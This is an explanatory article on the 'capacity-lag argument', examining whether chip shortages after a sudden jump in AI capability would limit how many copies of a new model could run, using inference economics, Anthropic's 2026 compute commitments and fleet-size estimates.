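# The lag between sudden AI capability jumps and the computing capacity available to run the new models

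## What does the capacity-lag argument claim?

According to the capacity-lag argument, an AI company that produces a model much more useful than its earlier ones may not have enough chips to meet demand for it in the first weeks and months. Companies order the chips that run their models months or years ahead, based on forecasts drawn from demand for the models they already sell. If the next model is far better than anyone planned for, it must at first run on hardware bought for a weaker one. Some people think this would limit how many copies of a powerful AI could act at once, and therefore see it as a source of safety.

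### How companies run a model

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, consists of a very large set of numbers called parameters or weights. Training adjusts those numbers by processing vast amounts of text. This can occupy tens of thousands of specialised processors for weeks or months, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, a spring 2026 interview with Lennart Heim, a policy researcher who co-founded the research group Epoch AI. Inference means running the trained model to produce output. A company trains a given model roughly once but pays for inference every time somebody uses it. Heim estimates that ten times as many users, each ten times as active, would need close to 100 times as much compute (computing power).

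Models read and write in tokens, units of text that average roughly three-quarters of an English word. They write answers one token at a time, so tokens per second is the natural measure of how much output a set of chips can produce.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through the example of running Kimi K2.6, a freely downloadable model with a trillion parameters, on a rack of 72 linked Nvidia chips. The rack first processes the user's whole input in parallel and stores intermediate results in memory. Then, for each token of output, it has to move the model's weights, about 500 gigabytes, from memory into the processors. This takes the same time for one user as for several hundred, so the operator serves many users together. In Epoch AI's idealised calculation, if each user sends 8,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back, the rack's total output rises with each extra user until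 there are about 870. With 25,000 tokens of input, typical of AI coding work, that number falls to about 130.

So a copy of a model is not a machine. It is one running instance of the model working on one stream of tasks, and hundreds of copies can share the same chips and the same stored weights. Each copy needs only its own slice of processing time and some memory for its intermediate results. The unit is a little blurry at the edges. *Counting AGIs*, a set of estimates written for a course on AI safety, points out that one system working at ten times human speed might better count as ten workers. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, there means a system that can do virtually anything a human professional can do, without supervision.)

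A company's inference fleet is all the chips, owned or rented, that it has assigned to running models at a given time. Most are graphics processors (GPUs) or similar chips built for AI, and they vary in age. Fierce Network's *My cunning plan to solve America's AI computing shortage*, a trade-press opinion piece, describes large cloud companies replacing their GPU clusters every two to three years and moving the older chips to less demanding work.

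The words "at a given time" matter in that definition because operators can change what their chips run. Weights are data, so an operator can replace one model's weights on a rack with another's if the new model fits. The same chips can also switch between inference and training. OpenAI shut down its video generator Sora to free computing power for other work, as Albergotti (2026) reported in *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation*. Elon Musk's company xAI moved GPUs from training to inference as use of its chatbot Grok grew in India, according to Creative Strategies' *We Do Not Have Enough Compute*.

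AI companies therefore partly choose the size of the inference fleet, and outsiders do not know it well. Heim cites reports that roughly 60% of compute went to research and development and the rest to serving users. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* estimates nearly the reverse, with about 60% serving customers, 30% training the next model and 10% running experiments, but calls these numbers extremely rough.

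### The argument in five premises

The capacity-lag argument has no canonical text. Its parts appear in various blog posts, interviews and forecasts, and none of the people cited below for a part has endorsed the whole argument.

An early piece comes from the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2022), in *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate*. He objected to the common assumption that anyone could clone an AI system an arbitrary number of times. The models of the day needed dozens of GPUs merely to store their parameters, and he expected later ones to need more. His point was about the physical size of models, though, and not about when companies buy chips. The closest thing to an explicit statement is in *Counting AGIs*, which gives the number of copies as a simple division:

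Compute ÷ Inference per AGI = AGI Population

If each AGI takes a great deal of compute to run, only a small number might run at first, and the world just after the invention would look much as it did just before. That still leaves out the timing. With the timing added, the argument goes like this:

1. Companies size their inference fleets to forecasts of demand, and they base the forecasts on earlier models.
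2. A much better model raises the use people want to make of it faster than the forecast allowed.
3. New capacity takes months to years to arrive.
4. Chips already in service cannot fill the gap at once.
5. So the new model starts with few copies, relative to the number that its users, or the AI itself, could put to work.

Premise 1 is about business, since cost is what stops a company from buying ten times the chips it expects to need. Heim says Anthropic, the developer of Claude, faces this problem. Overbuilding would tie up huge sums in idle capacity, so the company wants to build exactly what it needs, "but you can't forecast it". Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives much the same reason why investors do not put everything into compute, which is that the costs are enormous and the returns deeply uncertain. Forecasts can miss in either direction.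 In late 2025 the industry worried that companies had bought too much, but by April 2026 Albergotti was hearing from several AI developers that they might have bought too little. A company that had overbought before a capability leap could use its spare capacity to meet some of the new demand.

Premise 2 treats two events as one, though they can happen separately. A capability jump is a gain in what the best model can do that is much larger than the recent trend predicts. A demand jump is a sudden rise in how much people want to use a model at its current price, and the capacity-lag argument depends on this second event. A good new product built on an old model could cause a demand jump without a capability jump. And a capability jump might take a while to produce a demand jump, because customers first have to work out what the model is good for and decide to spend money on it.

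The best reason to expect a lag is the value of the work the new models could do. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Why compute might get 10x more expensive* describes a hypothetical AI that is as good as a human software engineer and runs on the equivalent of a single H100, an Nvidia GPU. At current engineering salaries, that chip ought to rent for over $250,000 a year, about 15 times the market price when the post was written. Buyers who could get an engineer's work for a fifteenth of an engineer's pay would want much more of it than any forecast based on chatbots had assumed. The figure is only a starting point, since the price of such work might fall once millions of AI engineers were doing it. The post raises this possibility but expresses doubt about it. There may also be little spare capacity to begin with. Epoch AI estimates that the world's inference capacity grows about 3.4-fold a year, while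 its proxies for demand have grown about tenfold. It warns that the proxies are imperfect, partly because they do not show how much of the growth went to small, cheap models.

Premise 3 concerns lead time, the interval between ordering chips, buildings or power and having them in service. It depends on factories, turbines and construction crews. Heim says that if there were 100 times more AI users tomorrow, the compute to serve them would not exist. In *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, Nesov estimates that it takes about two years to get from the 2024 release of one Nvidia rack system to its first installations at the scale of a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Some of the delay also has commercial causes. Heim says that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, would go bankrupt if it built a factory without a customer and then ran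 it below 80% of capacity. TSMC therefore has to guess at demand, as AI companies do, and has the same reasons to be cautious.

The argument depends most on premise 4, which combines a physical constraint with a business one. The supply of chips is limited, and not every chip suits every model. A very large model needs racks whose chips share enough fast memory to hold it. Nesov argues that companies wanting to serve a flagship model with tens of trillions of parameters between 2026 and 2028 would need Google's chips or some other alternative to Nvidia's, because Nvidia's own systems for such models would not exist in sufficient numbers until late 2028 at the earliest. The business constraint is that existing chips are already in use. Moving them to another use, model or company, called reallocation, may mean breaking a contract, closing a product or delaying a training run.

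The capacity lag is the time between a jump in demand and the point when capacity has grown enough to meet it. Long lead times for new chips matter much less if companies can reallocate existing ones quickly and in large numbers. Readers of *Counting AGIs* debated this in the comments. One argued that a company with the only AGI could outbid everybody for rented compute, because it could turn each chip directly into revenue, and that it would keep buying until AGIs ran on most of the world's chips. Another replied that in the first round of buying the company would still face competing bidders, existing contracts, and customers who take time to decide, so it would add only a small fraction of the world's total. The authors leaned towards the second view but said it was not obvious how fast the developer's share would grow. Nobody claimed that reallocation is instantaneous or impossible, so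 the crux is how long it takes and whether anything important happens in the meantime.

An older idea in AI forecasting describes the opposite situation. *Hardware overhang* (2018), by the research group AI Impacts, gives a standard definition of a hardware overhang, now more often called a compute overhang, as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time the software for them does. Once developers had one such system, they could use the existing hardware to run more and would probably soon have a large number. A 2024 post, *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, adopts this definition and argues that language models make an overhang likely, because training one takes several orders of magnitude more compute than running a single copy. AI Impacts also described the alternative, in which the software arrives while the hardware to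 run it is still expensive, so that the first powerful AI "continues to be rare". Writers have since used the term more broadly. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (Newman, 2026) applies it to the chip-making capacity, digital text and other ingredients that were already available before the AI boom began.

### Rationed customers or few copies?

Premise 5 says that copies will be few relative to what users or the AI could employ. This is easily confused with two further claims, that the total number of copies will be small and that the developer will have to ration its customers, whether by usage caps, higher prices or steering people to a smaller model. The developer may have to ration its customers even if the total number of copies is large.

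As an invented example, if a fleet could run one million copies of a new model and customers wanted ten million, nine-tenths of the demand would go unmet and prices would rise, but a million copies would still be running. *Counting AGIs* estimates that between thousands and tens of thousands of human researchers are behind recent AI progress, so a million capable copies would be an enormous addition to that workforce even during a shortage.

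Rationing is a sign that a company's chips are busy. Scientific American reported that paying users of Claude ran through five-hour allowances in 20 minutes in March 2026. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic's chips were close to fully occupied at peak hours. This is evidence of a gap between demand and capacity, but it doesn't show how many copies of Claude were running.

The first four premises do not cover how much computing capacity one copy uses, so they cannot establish that the total is small. The argument also needs the premise that each copy takes up a large part of the available fleet. This could be true of a future model that is too big for all but a few of the newest racks, or one that reaches human-level results only by working through problems at great length. If a model needed a thousand tokens where a person would need one, the fleet could run only a thousandth as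 many workers. But the premise has to be shown by calculation, and most published calculations suggest that each copy would use only a small part of the fleet. *Counting AGIs* estimates an initial population of tens of thousands to hundreds of millions of human-professional equivalents, and most of its methods give results near the top of that range.

Customers' experience is also a poor guide to the total because developers use the models too. A developer can keep copies for its own research while it turns outside business away. But Inference Magazine points out that AI researchers running inside a company would compete for chips with the experiments they were meant to carry out, and that if their ideas were no better than those of the best humans, the company would do best to run none of them. A developer may therefore run few copies on a given task because it prefers to use its compute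 elsewhere, even when it has enough chips to run many.

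## Why are fleets sized to forecasts made before the new model exists?

Anthropic usually buys computing capacity 12 to 18 months before it needs it, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Tom's Hardware's account of the prospectus the company filed in October 2026. On that schedule, between March and September 2025 it would have ordered most of the chips that ran Claude Opus 5.5, which it released in September 2026. Opus 5.5 didn't exist yet, so the company had to guess how much it would need from the sales of its earlier models. It took in $1.4 billion from July to September 2025 and $17.0 billion in the same three months of 2026, according to Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

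### Long contracts and short-notice customers

An AI developer first estimates demand one to two years ahead, because building or reserving a data centre takes about that long. The range can be wide. In December 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did not know whether its revenue would reach $20 billion or $50 billion the following year, according to Sources' *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning*. The developer then picks a total amount of compute that it could afford across most of that range, and signs contracts for it with cloud companies and chip suppliers. Once the chips are running, they are divided between serving customers and training new models. Amodei says a developer may have a target for this split, but demand ends up determining it.

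Anthropic's commitments to its cloud suppliers are much firmer than its customers' commitments to Anthropic. It has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon's cloud division by April 2036. It must pay any shortfall and can cancel only if Amazon commits a serious breach, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*. Its contracts with Google and Microsoft have similar minimums, bringing the total to at least $276.2 billion. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, adds that Anthropic pays only as the suppliers deliver the capacity. If a data centre opens late, Anthropic pays later but has fewer chips than it planned for.

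By contrast, about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage. Many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). In June 2026 the company had only about $10.8 billion of signed business left to deliver. To narrow the mismatch, it has been offering cheaper tokens to customers who commit to a minimum spend over several years.

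### The cost of guessing too high

In a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei explained how he decides how much compute to order. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and began 2026 at an annual rate of about $10 billion. Two more years at that pace would take it to $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. A company that trusted the trend could order $1 trillion a year of compute starting at the end of 2027, or $5 trillion over five years. But if revenue came to $800 billion instead, Amodei said, "there's no hedge on earth that could stop me from going bankrupt". He thought bankruptcy would also follow if growth arrived a year late or was fivefold a year instead of tenfold.

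The $800 billion figure is the weakest part of this argument, because the company in the example spends every dollar of expected revenue on compute, so any shortfall produces a loss. Later in the interview, Amodei described a hypothetical company that spends $100 billion a year on compute, uses half of it to serve customers, and earns $150 billion. That company could lose a third of its revenue before it started losing money. If Anthropic kept to the same ratio while expecting $1 trillion, it would buy about $670 billion of compute a year, and revenue of $800 billion would still cover it. But it would be ruined if growth came a year late, which would leave revenue at $100 billion at the end of 2027, or if growth were fivefold, which would leave it at $250 billion.

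Amodei thought that what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" could exist within one or two years. He was less sure how long trillions of dollars in revenue would take to follow, and said it could be one year, two, or conceivably five. New medicines, for example, still have to be tested, manufactured and approved. So a developer might correctly predict a capability jump and still decline to buy chips for it, because it would have to start paying for them before the revenue arrived.

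Patel objected that if the geniuses were real, the developer wouldn't have to wait for customers, because it could set them to work starting companies or doing AI research. He said he would happily buy $5 trillion of compute for that. Amodei asked how much more a company would gain from $1 trillion of compute a year than from $300 billion, and Patel replied that it would gain a lot if a competitor was buying the trillion. They did not settle the disagreement, which matters for the capacity-lag argument because a developer that took Patel's view would build a much larger fleet in advance.

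Amodei also pointed out that nobody could make all the chips needed to meet the boldest forecasts. He estimated that the whole industry was adding 10 to 15 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2026 and that this figure was roughly tripling each year, which would bring it to about 300 gigawatts in 2029. At $10 billion to $15 billion a year per gigawatt, that would come to trillions of dollars a year. The industry as a whole might therefore come close to what Patel wanted by the end of the decade, but a single company that tries to get there early risks bankruptcy.

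Anthropic accepted some risk of buying too much computing capacity and some risk of buying too little. Amodei said the company had bought enough to do well if demand was strong, but not enough for another full year of tenfold growth.

### Ordering under uncertainty

Operations researchers have a standard model for this kind of choice, known as the newsvendor problem. A newspaper seller has to buy the day's papers in the morning without knowing how many people will want one. Each paper too few costs the seller a lost sale (the shortage cost), and each paper too many costs what the seller paid for it (the surplus cost). The best order is the one at which

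Probability that the order covers demand = Shortage cost ÷ (Shortage cost + Surplus cost)

This is because adding one more paper to the order avoids a shortage cost if demand exceeds the original order, and adds a surplus cost if it doesn't. The seller should keep adding papers as long as the expected shortage cost avoided is greater than the expected surplus cost added. When demand can take only a few values, the seller picks the smallest order whose probability of covering demand is at least the fraction on the right.

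Suppose an AI company is ordering chips for next year (the numbers here are invented). It thinks demand will grow 3x with probability 0.3, 10x with probability 0.5 and 80x with probability 0.2. It also thinks that being one unit short of capacity costs as much as having one unit too many, so its best order is the smallest one with at least a 0.5 probability of covering demand. An order for 3x covers demand with probability 0.3 and an order for 10x with probability 0.8, so the company orders for 10x.

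The table shows the penalty for each choice. One unit of capacity is the size of today's fleet, and each unit of error adds 1 to the penalty.

| Order | Cost if demand is 3x | Cost if demand is 10x | Cost if demand is 80x | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 0 | 7 | 77 | 18.9 |
| 10x | 7 | 0 | 70 | 16.1 |
| 80x | 77 | 70 | 0 | 58.1 |

If the 80x case then happens, the company has an eighth of the chips it needs, even though its order was reasonable. It gave the jump a one-in-five chance, and the average of its forecasts was almost 22x, but building for 80x would have left most of the fleet idle four times out of five. The larger order would make sense only if a missing chip cost the company more than four times as much as an idle one, or if the company thought the 80x case more likely than not.

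Real companies differ from the newspaper seller in ways that can raise or lower their orders. In the newsvendor model, every surplus chip adds the same loss, but an AI company that buys far too many can go bankrupt, so a cautious company orders less. Amodei has said that Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). If that were a newsvendor order, it would imply that an idle chip costs nine times as much as a missing one. But Amodei's test is whether Anthropic could pay for the chips in a bad year. That is easier to pass than a test of whether customers would use them all, because profit margins and cash in the bank can cover some of the cost of idle chips.

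A developer that overestimates demand can also use the spare chips to train better models, as Amodei noted, which makes a large order less risky. The option to rent chips at short notice, by contrast, reduces the need to buy in advance. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic used $5.0 billion of short-term compute at prices well above those in its long-term contracts. Together with a $2.0 billion charge related to charitable donations, this turned a second-quarter operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million, according to Rijo.

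### Planning for 10x and growing at 80x

Something like the 80x case seems to have happened to Anthropic in early 2026. The French technology site Clubic reported in May that, according to Amodei, the company had planned its capacity for growth of 10x a year, while revenue and usage in the first quarter had grown at about 80x annualized. Growth would have reached 80x only if it had continued at that rate for a full year, so these figures don't mean that Anthropic had only an eighth of the chips it needed.

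Growth of 80x a year is about 3x a quarter (the fourth root of 80). Anthropic had planned for 10x a year, or about 1.8x a quarter, so after three months demand was about 1.7 times the plan. If both rates had continued, demand would have been 2.8 times the plan after six months and 8 times after a year.

They did not continue. The company's revenue for the whole of 2025 was $4.59 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*. Combined with Rijo's quarterly figures, this puts revenue at about $2.0 billion in the last quarter of 2025, then $4.7 billion, $11.6 billion and $17.0 billion in the next three, which is growth of 2.3-fold, 2.4-fold and 1.5-fold. These totals smooth out growth within each quarter, so they don't contradict Amodei's 3x. Over the three quarters together, revenue grew 8.3-fold, about 1.5 times the 5.6-fold growth that a steady 10x a year would have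 produced. Anthropic's stated run rate exceeded the plan by a similar factor. It rose from about $10 billion at the start of the year to $47 billion in May 2026, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), while the plan implied about $26 billion.

The shortage could have been larger than these ratios suggest, because Anthropic's revenue and usage figures leave out unmet demand from customers who hit a usage cap or gave up. The starting point is also uncertain, since Amodei's remark in February suggests that the company had bought somewhat less computing capacity than it would need for a year of tenfold growth.

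A company's revenue only loosely indicates how many chips it needs. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic's revenue rose 14-fold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while its spending on compute rose less than fourfold and the portion spent on serving customers rose only 2.3-fold. Some combination of higher prices, more efficient models and fuller use of chips must have made up the difference. If each chip can generate several times more revenue than it did a year earlier, revenue can far exceed the plan without an equally large shortage of chips.

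The same figures fit Amodei's view that developers profit when they underestimate demand. Anthropic's compute bill fell from about twice its revenue to 55% of it within a year. According to Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, the company says its revenue grew faster than the cost of capacity it had committed to in advance.

### What Anthropic has committed to

Most of these numbers come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, and from later amendments. A company must file an S-1 before selling shares to the public in the United States. In the filing, Anthropic says it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute".

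This sentence deserves some caution because investors like to hear that a company can sell everything it makes. The $5.0 billion of short-term compute is better evidence, because few companies would pay so much extra for chips they didn't need. But the newsletter thezvi noted that growth slowed in the third quarter, while customers were unhappy with several of Anthropic's models and OpenAI had an impressive rival. Weaker demand may therefore have limited growth by then too, even if Anthropic was still short of chips.

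Published totals for Anthropic's commitments range from $518 billion to $900.9 billion, but they come from different dates and include different things. The lowest is a September figure from Reuters, based on a confidential draft of the prospectus. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* compares that figure with later estimates. The first public version of the prospectus left the total blank, so journalists added up the individual deals and got roughly $800 billion. Anthropic filled in its own total a week later.

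| Total | Date | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| At least $518 billion | Reuters report, 29 September | Expected spending over a decade, from the confidential draft |
| $782–807 billion | After the filing of 26 October | Tom's Hardware's sum of the deals named in the filing, mixing minimums, maximums and estimates |
| $895.4 billion | Amendment of 2 November | Anthropic's total for purchase commitments and leases signed as of and after 30 September |
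| $900.9 billion | Amendment of 10 November | An updated version of that total |

The $895.4 billion total excludes $125–150 billion of planned spending on Google's chips and more than $20 billion on AMD's because those deals have no fixed dollar commitment, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. Tom's Hardware included both in its sum, which was about $90 billion lower. Without them, that sum falls to about $640 billion, so Anthropic's total probably includes some $250 billion of agreements that the first filing did not describe individually.

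About 80% of the spending in the draft either could not be cancelled or was owed even if Anthropic did not use the capacity. The share may be lower for the later totals. Anthropic can leave its contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and its leases of Google-designed chips from Broadcom, only in narrow circumstances, such as a breach by the supplier. These commitments total about $437 billion, roughly half of the $895.4 billion. Some of the smaller contracts are almost as strict. The largest flexible contract, worth up to $120.5 billion, is with SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok. Once its initial periods finish in early 2027, either Anthropic or SpaceXAI can end it on 90 days' notice.

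The headline totals make the near-term commitment look larger than it is. According to EconoTimes, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, with nearly all the rest spread from 2031 to 2045. The $70.7 billion is close to a year's revenue at the pace of the third quarter of 2026. That is a very large sum for a company whose customers can leave, but far less than the $1 trillion a year in Amodei's example.

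### Companies that order ahead of demand

Other companies have been willing to build much further ahead of proven demand. In 2025 OpenAI announced partnerships with Nvidia, Broadcom, Oracle and AMD for over 30 gigawatts of capacity, while Anthropic was reportedly planning at least ten, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei suggests OpenAI doesn't "really understand the risks they're taking"*. Much about OpenAI's deals remained unclear, and an announced partnership is not the same as a binding order. The large cloud and internet companies had more concrete plans for 2026, with Amazon planning $200 billion of capital spending, Alphabet up to $185 billion and Meta up to $135 billion, according to Ma's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (2026).

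Amodei thinks some of his competitors have not worked out the risks they are taking. He may be right, but sensible companies could also have reasons to order more than Anthropic does. Under the newsvendor rule, the best order is larger when an idle chip costs less or a missing chip costs more. Idle chips cost Amazon and Alphabet less because they can rent them to other customers and have profitable businesses that could absorb a loss. A developer that expects to fall permanently behind if it runs short will put a higher cost on a missing chip.

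Such a company would have a shorter capacity lag after a demand jump, or none. In the illustration above, a company that had ordered for 80x could serve all its customers from the first day. In the more likely cases, much of its fleet would sit idle unless it found other work for the chips: about 88% if demand grew 10x, and 96% if it grew 3x. Cautious developers can also benefit from another company's large order if the owner is willing to rent out the chips. SpaceXAI's chips were serving a competitor of Grok within months of a deal.

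Anthropic has become a less cautious buyer. Its minimum purchase commitments, not counting leases, rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion six months later, according to Tom's Hardware. Much of this capacity will arrive from 2027 onwards, but Anthropic decided how much to buy during the boom of 2026. It warns investors that its margins may shrink as new hardware arrives before the revenue to pay for it. If that happens, there could be spare chips to run a new model released in 2027 or 2028.

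## How many copies of a new model could the existing fleet run on its first day?

The number of copies a fleet can run at once is a simple division:

Copies = Fleet output (tokens per second) ÷ Speed of each copy (tokens per second)

The Chinese developer DeepSeek published enough data about one day of its service in early 2025 to estimate how many copies its fleet was running. Its models generated 168 billion tokens in 24 hours, at 20 to 22 tokens per second for each user, according to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025). The fleet therefore averaged about 1.9 million tokens per second, enough for roughly 90,000 copies at once. DeepSeek reported that the fleet averaged about 1,800 chips that day, so each chip was running around 50 copies.

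### What limits a fleet's output

How fast a chip can run a model depends on how much arithmetic it can do per second and on its memory bandwidth, the amount of data it can move per second from its memory to its processors. Arithmetic usually limits how fast the model reads, because the chips use each weight thousands of times per fetch. Bandwidth usually limits how fast it writes, because the chips must fetch the weights and every copy's stored results again for each new token.

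Epoch AI's model of inference, published in May 2026, puts numbers on both limits for a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6. Suppose *B* users each send 8,000 tokens and get 1,000 back. The arithmetic takes about 1.5*B* milliseconds, most of it for reading. Moving the data takes about 869 + 0.5*B* milliseconds. The 869 milliseconds is the time needed to fetch the weights a thousand times, once per token of output, and the 0.5*B* is for each user's own stored results. Operators can overlap the two jobs by doing arithmetic for the next batch of users while moving data for the current one, so the total time is whichever is longer:

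Time for a batch = max(1.5*B*, 869 + 0.5*B*) milliseconds

Going from 100 users to 400 adds only 16% to the time. The two times are equal at about 870 users, and beyond that the rack's output levels off at around 670,000 tokens per second.

The rack can still take on more users after that point by giving each a smaller share of its output. With 870 users, each would get over 700 tokens per second in this idealised calculation, far faster than a person can read. At 35 tokens per second each, the same output would serve about 19,000 users. Their stored results would take up about 5 terabytes and fit in the rack's 13.4 terabytes of memory alongside the half-terabyte of weights.

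The number of copies depends heavily on the assumed context length, which is how much text each copy has to keep available. One copy's stored results grow from about 280 megabytes at 8,000 tokens to about 4.5 gigabytes at 128,000, and the chips have to move all of that data for every token they write. The amount of arithmetic also grows faster than the length of the text, because the model compares each token with all the earlier ones.

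Operators can also use speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model guesses the next few tokens and the main model checks them all at once. One fetch of the weights can then yield several tokens. Epoch AI estimates that this raises total output by 1.6 to 2 times.

### The world's newest chips at the end of 2025

Epoch AI applied its model to all of the about 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, which had roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. It assumed that all the chips were in 72-chip racks and running Kimi K2.6.

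Real racks are slower than their specifications suggest, so Epoch AI calibrated the model against 111 benchmark runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same architecture. The best fit had chips achieving 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated bandwidth, with a 5-millisecond delay per token. This lowered the estimate for one GB200 rack from 640,000 to 400,000 tokens per second.

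The first two columns below give Epoch AI's results. The third divides them by 35 tokens per second, which Epoch AI considers about the slowest speed users will accept. The last column divides the third by 100 to represent a company that has a tenth of these chips and a new model that takes ten times as much computing to run as Kimi K2.6.

| Tokens read per 1,000 written | Output of all the chips, tokens per second | Copies at 35 tokens per second | Copies for one company |
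|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 570 million | 5.7 million |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 170 million | 1.7 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 14 million | 140,000 |

The top row is close to an average request, and the middle row is close to an average AI coding request. Long coding sessions can reach or exceed the bottom row. The last column also assumes that the company switches all these chips to the new model on the first day.

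### How wrong could these numbers be?

The company's share of the chips, the computation its model requires, the speed of each copy and Epoch AI's estimate of total output are all uncertain. The calculation only multiplies and divides them, so a tenfold error in any one changes the answer tenfold.

A tenth of these chips, or about 4% of the world's AI computing power, looks about right for a leading developer's inference fleet. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the world total in 2025, or 7–10% each on average, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that OpenAI was using about 44% of its compute for inference in autumn 2025. If the other two did the same, the average inference fleet was 3–4% of the world total. That figure may rise, since the top developers could have a much larger share of the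 world's compute within a few years, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

The cost of running the model is harder to estimate. Kimi K2.6 is about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, so a model that surprised everybody would probably cost more to run. OpenAI charged 7.5 times Kimi's price for GPT-5.5, its April 2026 model. Epoch AI guesses that half of OpenAI's price is profit and that Kimi's developer sells close to cost. If so, GPT-5.5 costs about four times as much to run as Kimi. The table assumes ten times Kimi's cost, which allows for a new model two to three times as expensive to run as GPT-5.5. If the new model cost 100 times as much to run as Kimi, the company could run between 14,000 and 570,000 copies.

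A company could choose a speed other than 35 tokens per second. At 350 tokens per second, it could run a tenth as many copies and get about the same amount of work from them, or somewhat less, because fewer copies can share the hardware at higher speeds. Slowing each copy to 3.5 tokens per second wouldn't allow ten times as many copies, because at 8,000 tokens of input a GB200 rack would run out of memory first.

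Epoch AI's estimate of total output may be a few times too high. Before calibration, its model overestimated the benchmark results fivefold on average. It was more accurate for the runs with the highest output, but even the largest of those used far fewer chips than a full rack, so the figure of 400,000 tokens per second, or about 5,600 per chip, is an extrapolation. In *Running DeepSeek R1 on B300*, the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis measured 1,779 tokens per second per chip on Nvidia's B300. That test used a different model and gave each user 50 tokens per second, so its result should be lower, but perhaps not by a factor of three.

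Context length has the largest effect. Increasing the input 16-fold, from 8,000 tokens to 128,000, cuts the number of copies 40-fold. At that rate, a tenfold error in the assumed context length would change the number of copies about twentyfold. At long context lengths, the table may underestimate the number of copies for AI agents, which work through a long task in many steps. Epoch AI assumes that every request is processed from scratch, but an agent mostly rereads text it has already processed, and the operator can store and reuse the results. DeepSeek reused stored results for 56% of its input tokens.

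So one large mistake in the assumptions would not make the number of copies small. If two of the assumptions were each ten times too optimistic, the company could run 57,000 copies with short inputs but only 1,400 with long ones.

The fleet has also grown since 2025. Capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in one year (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*), and the world had about 20 million AI chips of all types by August 2026 (Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*). A new Epoch AI estimate, published in October 2026, starts instead from the high-bandwidth memory that every advanced AI chip needs. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) calculates how many GB300-class chips could be supplied by the memory projected to ship from 2025 to 2027. Those chips could run 33–171 million agents at once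 on the best current models, or billions on cheaper ones. A company with 4% of the chips could run 1.3–6.8 million agents on the best models. Some of the chips may not be in service until after 2027, though, because data centres take time to build.

### How much work does a copy do?

At 35 tokens per second, a copy that runs day and night generates about 3 million tokens a day. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* converts this into human labour in two ways. The first uses the speed of human thought, about 380 words per minute or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which would make one copy equal to more than 12 people. The second uses the number of tokens a model needs to do a person's job, since it may need more than the person does. GPT-5 used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, which scales to 0.8–8 million for an eight-hour day.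 At that rate, one copy would do between 0.4 and 4 days of human work per day.

The second method is more informative because it measures finished work. It suggests a copy is worth roughly one worker, give or take a factor of four, but only on tasks the model can do. In autumn 2025, there were many jobs that no number of copies of GPT-5 could have done.

Epoch AI used both methods to estimate how many "digital workers" OpenAI could deploy, and got a median of 7 million with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million. It estimated OpenAI's output at about 19 trillion tokens a day, based on the company's chips and the number of ChatGPT messages. That is 220 million tokens per second, enough for about 6 million copies at 35 tokens per second each, close to the 5.7 million in the table. The match is somewhat reassuring because the OpenAI estimate used a different model and relied partly on actual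 usage.

The estimate is much lower if a digital worker needs as much computing power as a human brain, perhaps 10^15 operations per second. OpenAI's inference chips would then support only about 100,000 workers. Nobody knows how much computing power the brain actually uses, and GPT-5 was already doing some human tasks with far less. But even 100,000 would be about ten times as many workers as the leading AI developers employ.

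### Running copies on the training cluster

The calculation so far leaves out the chips that trained the new model, which are the basis of the compute overhang argument. Frontier models commonly train on tens of thousands of GPUs, while running one takes only a few dozen, as Epoch AI points out in an analysis of why AI systems benefit from scale. A cluster of 30,000 GPUs could therefore hold about 1,000 installations of a model that needs 30 GPUs. If each installation served several hundred copies, the cluster could run several hundred thousand copies in total.

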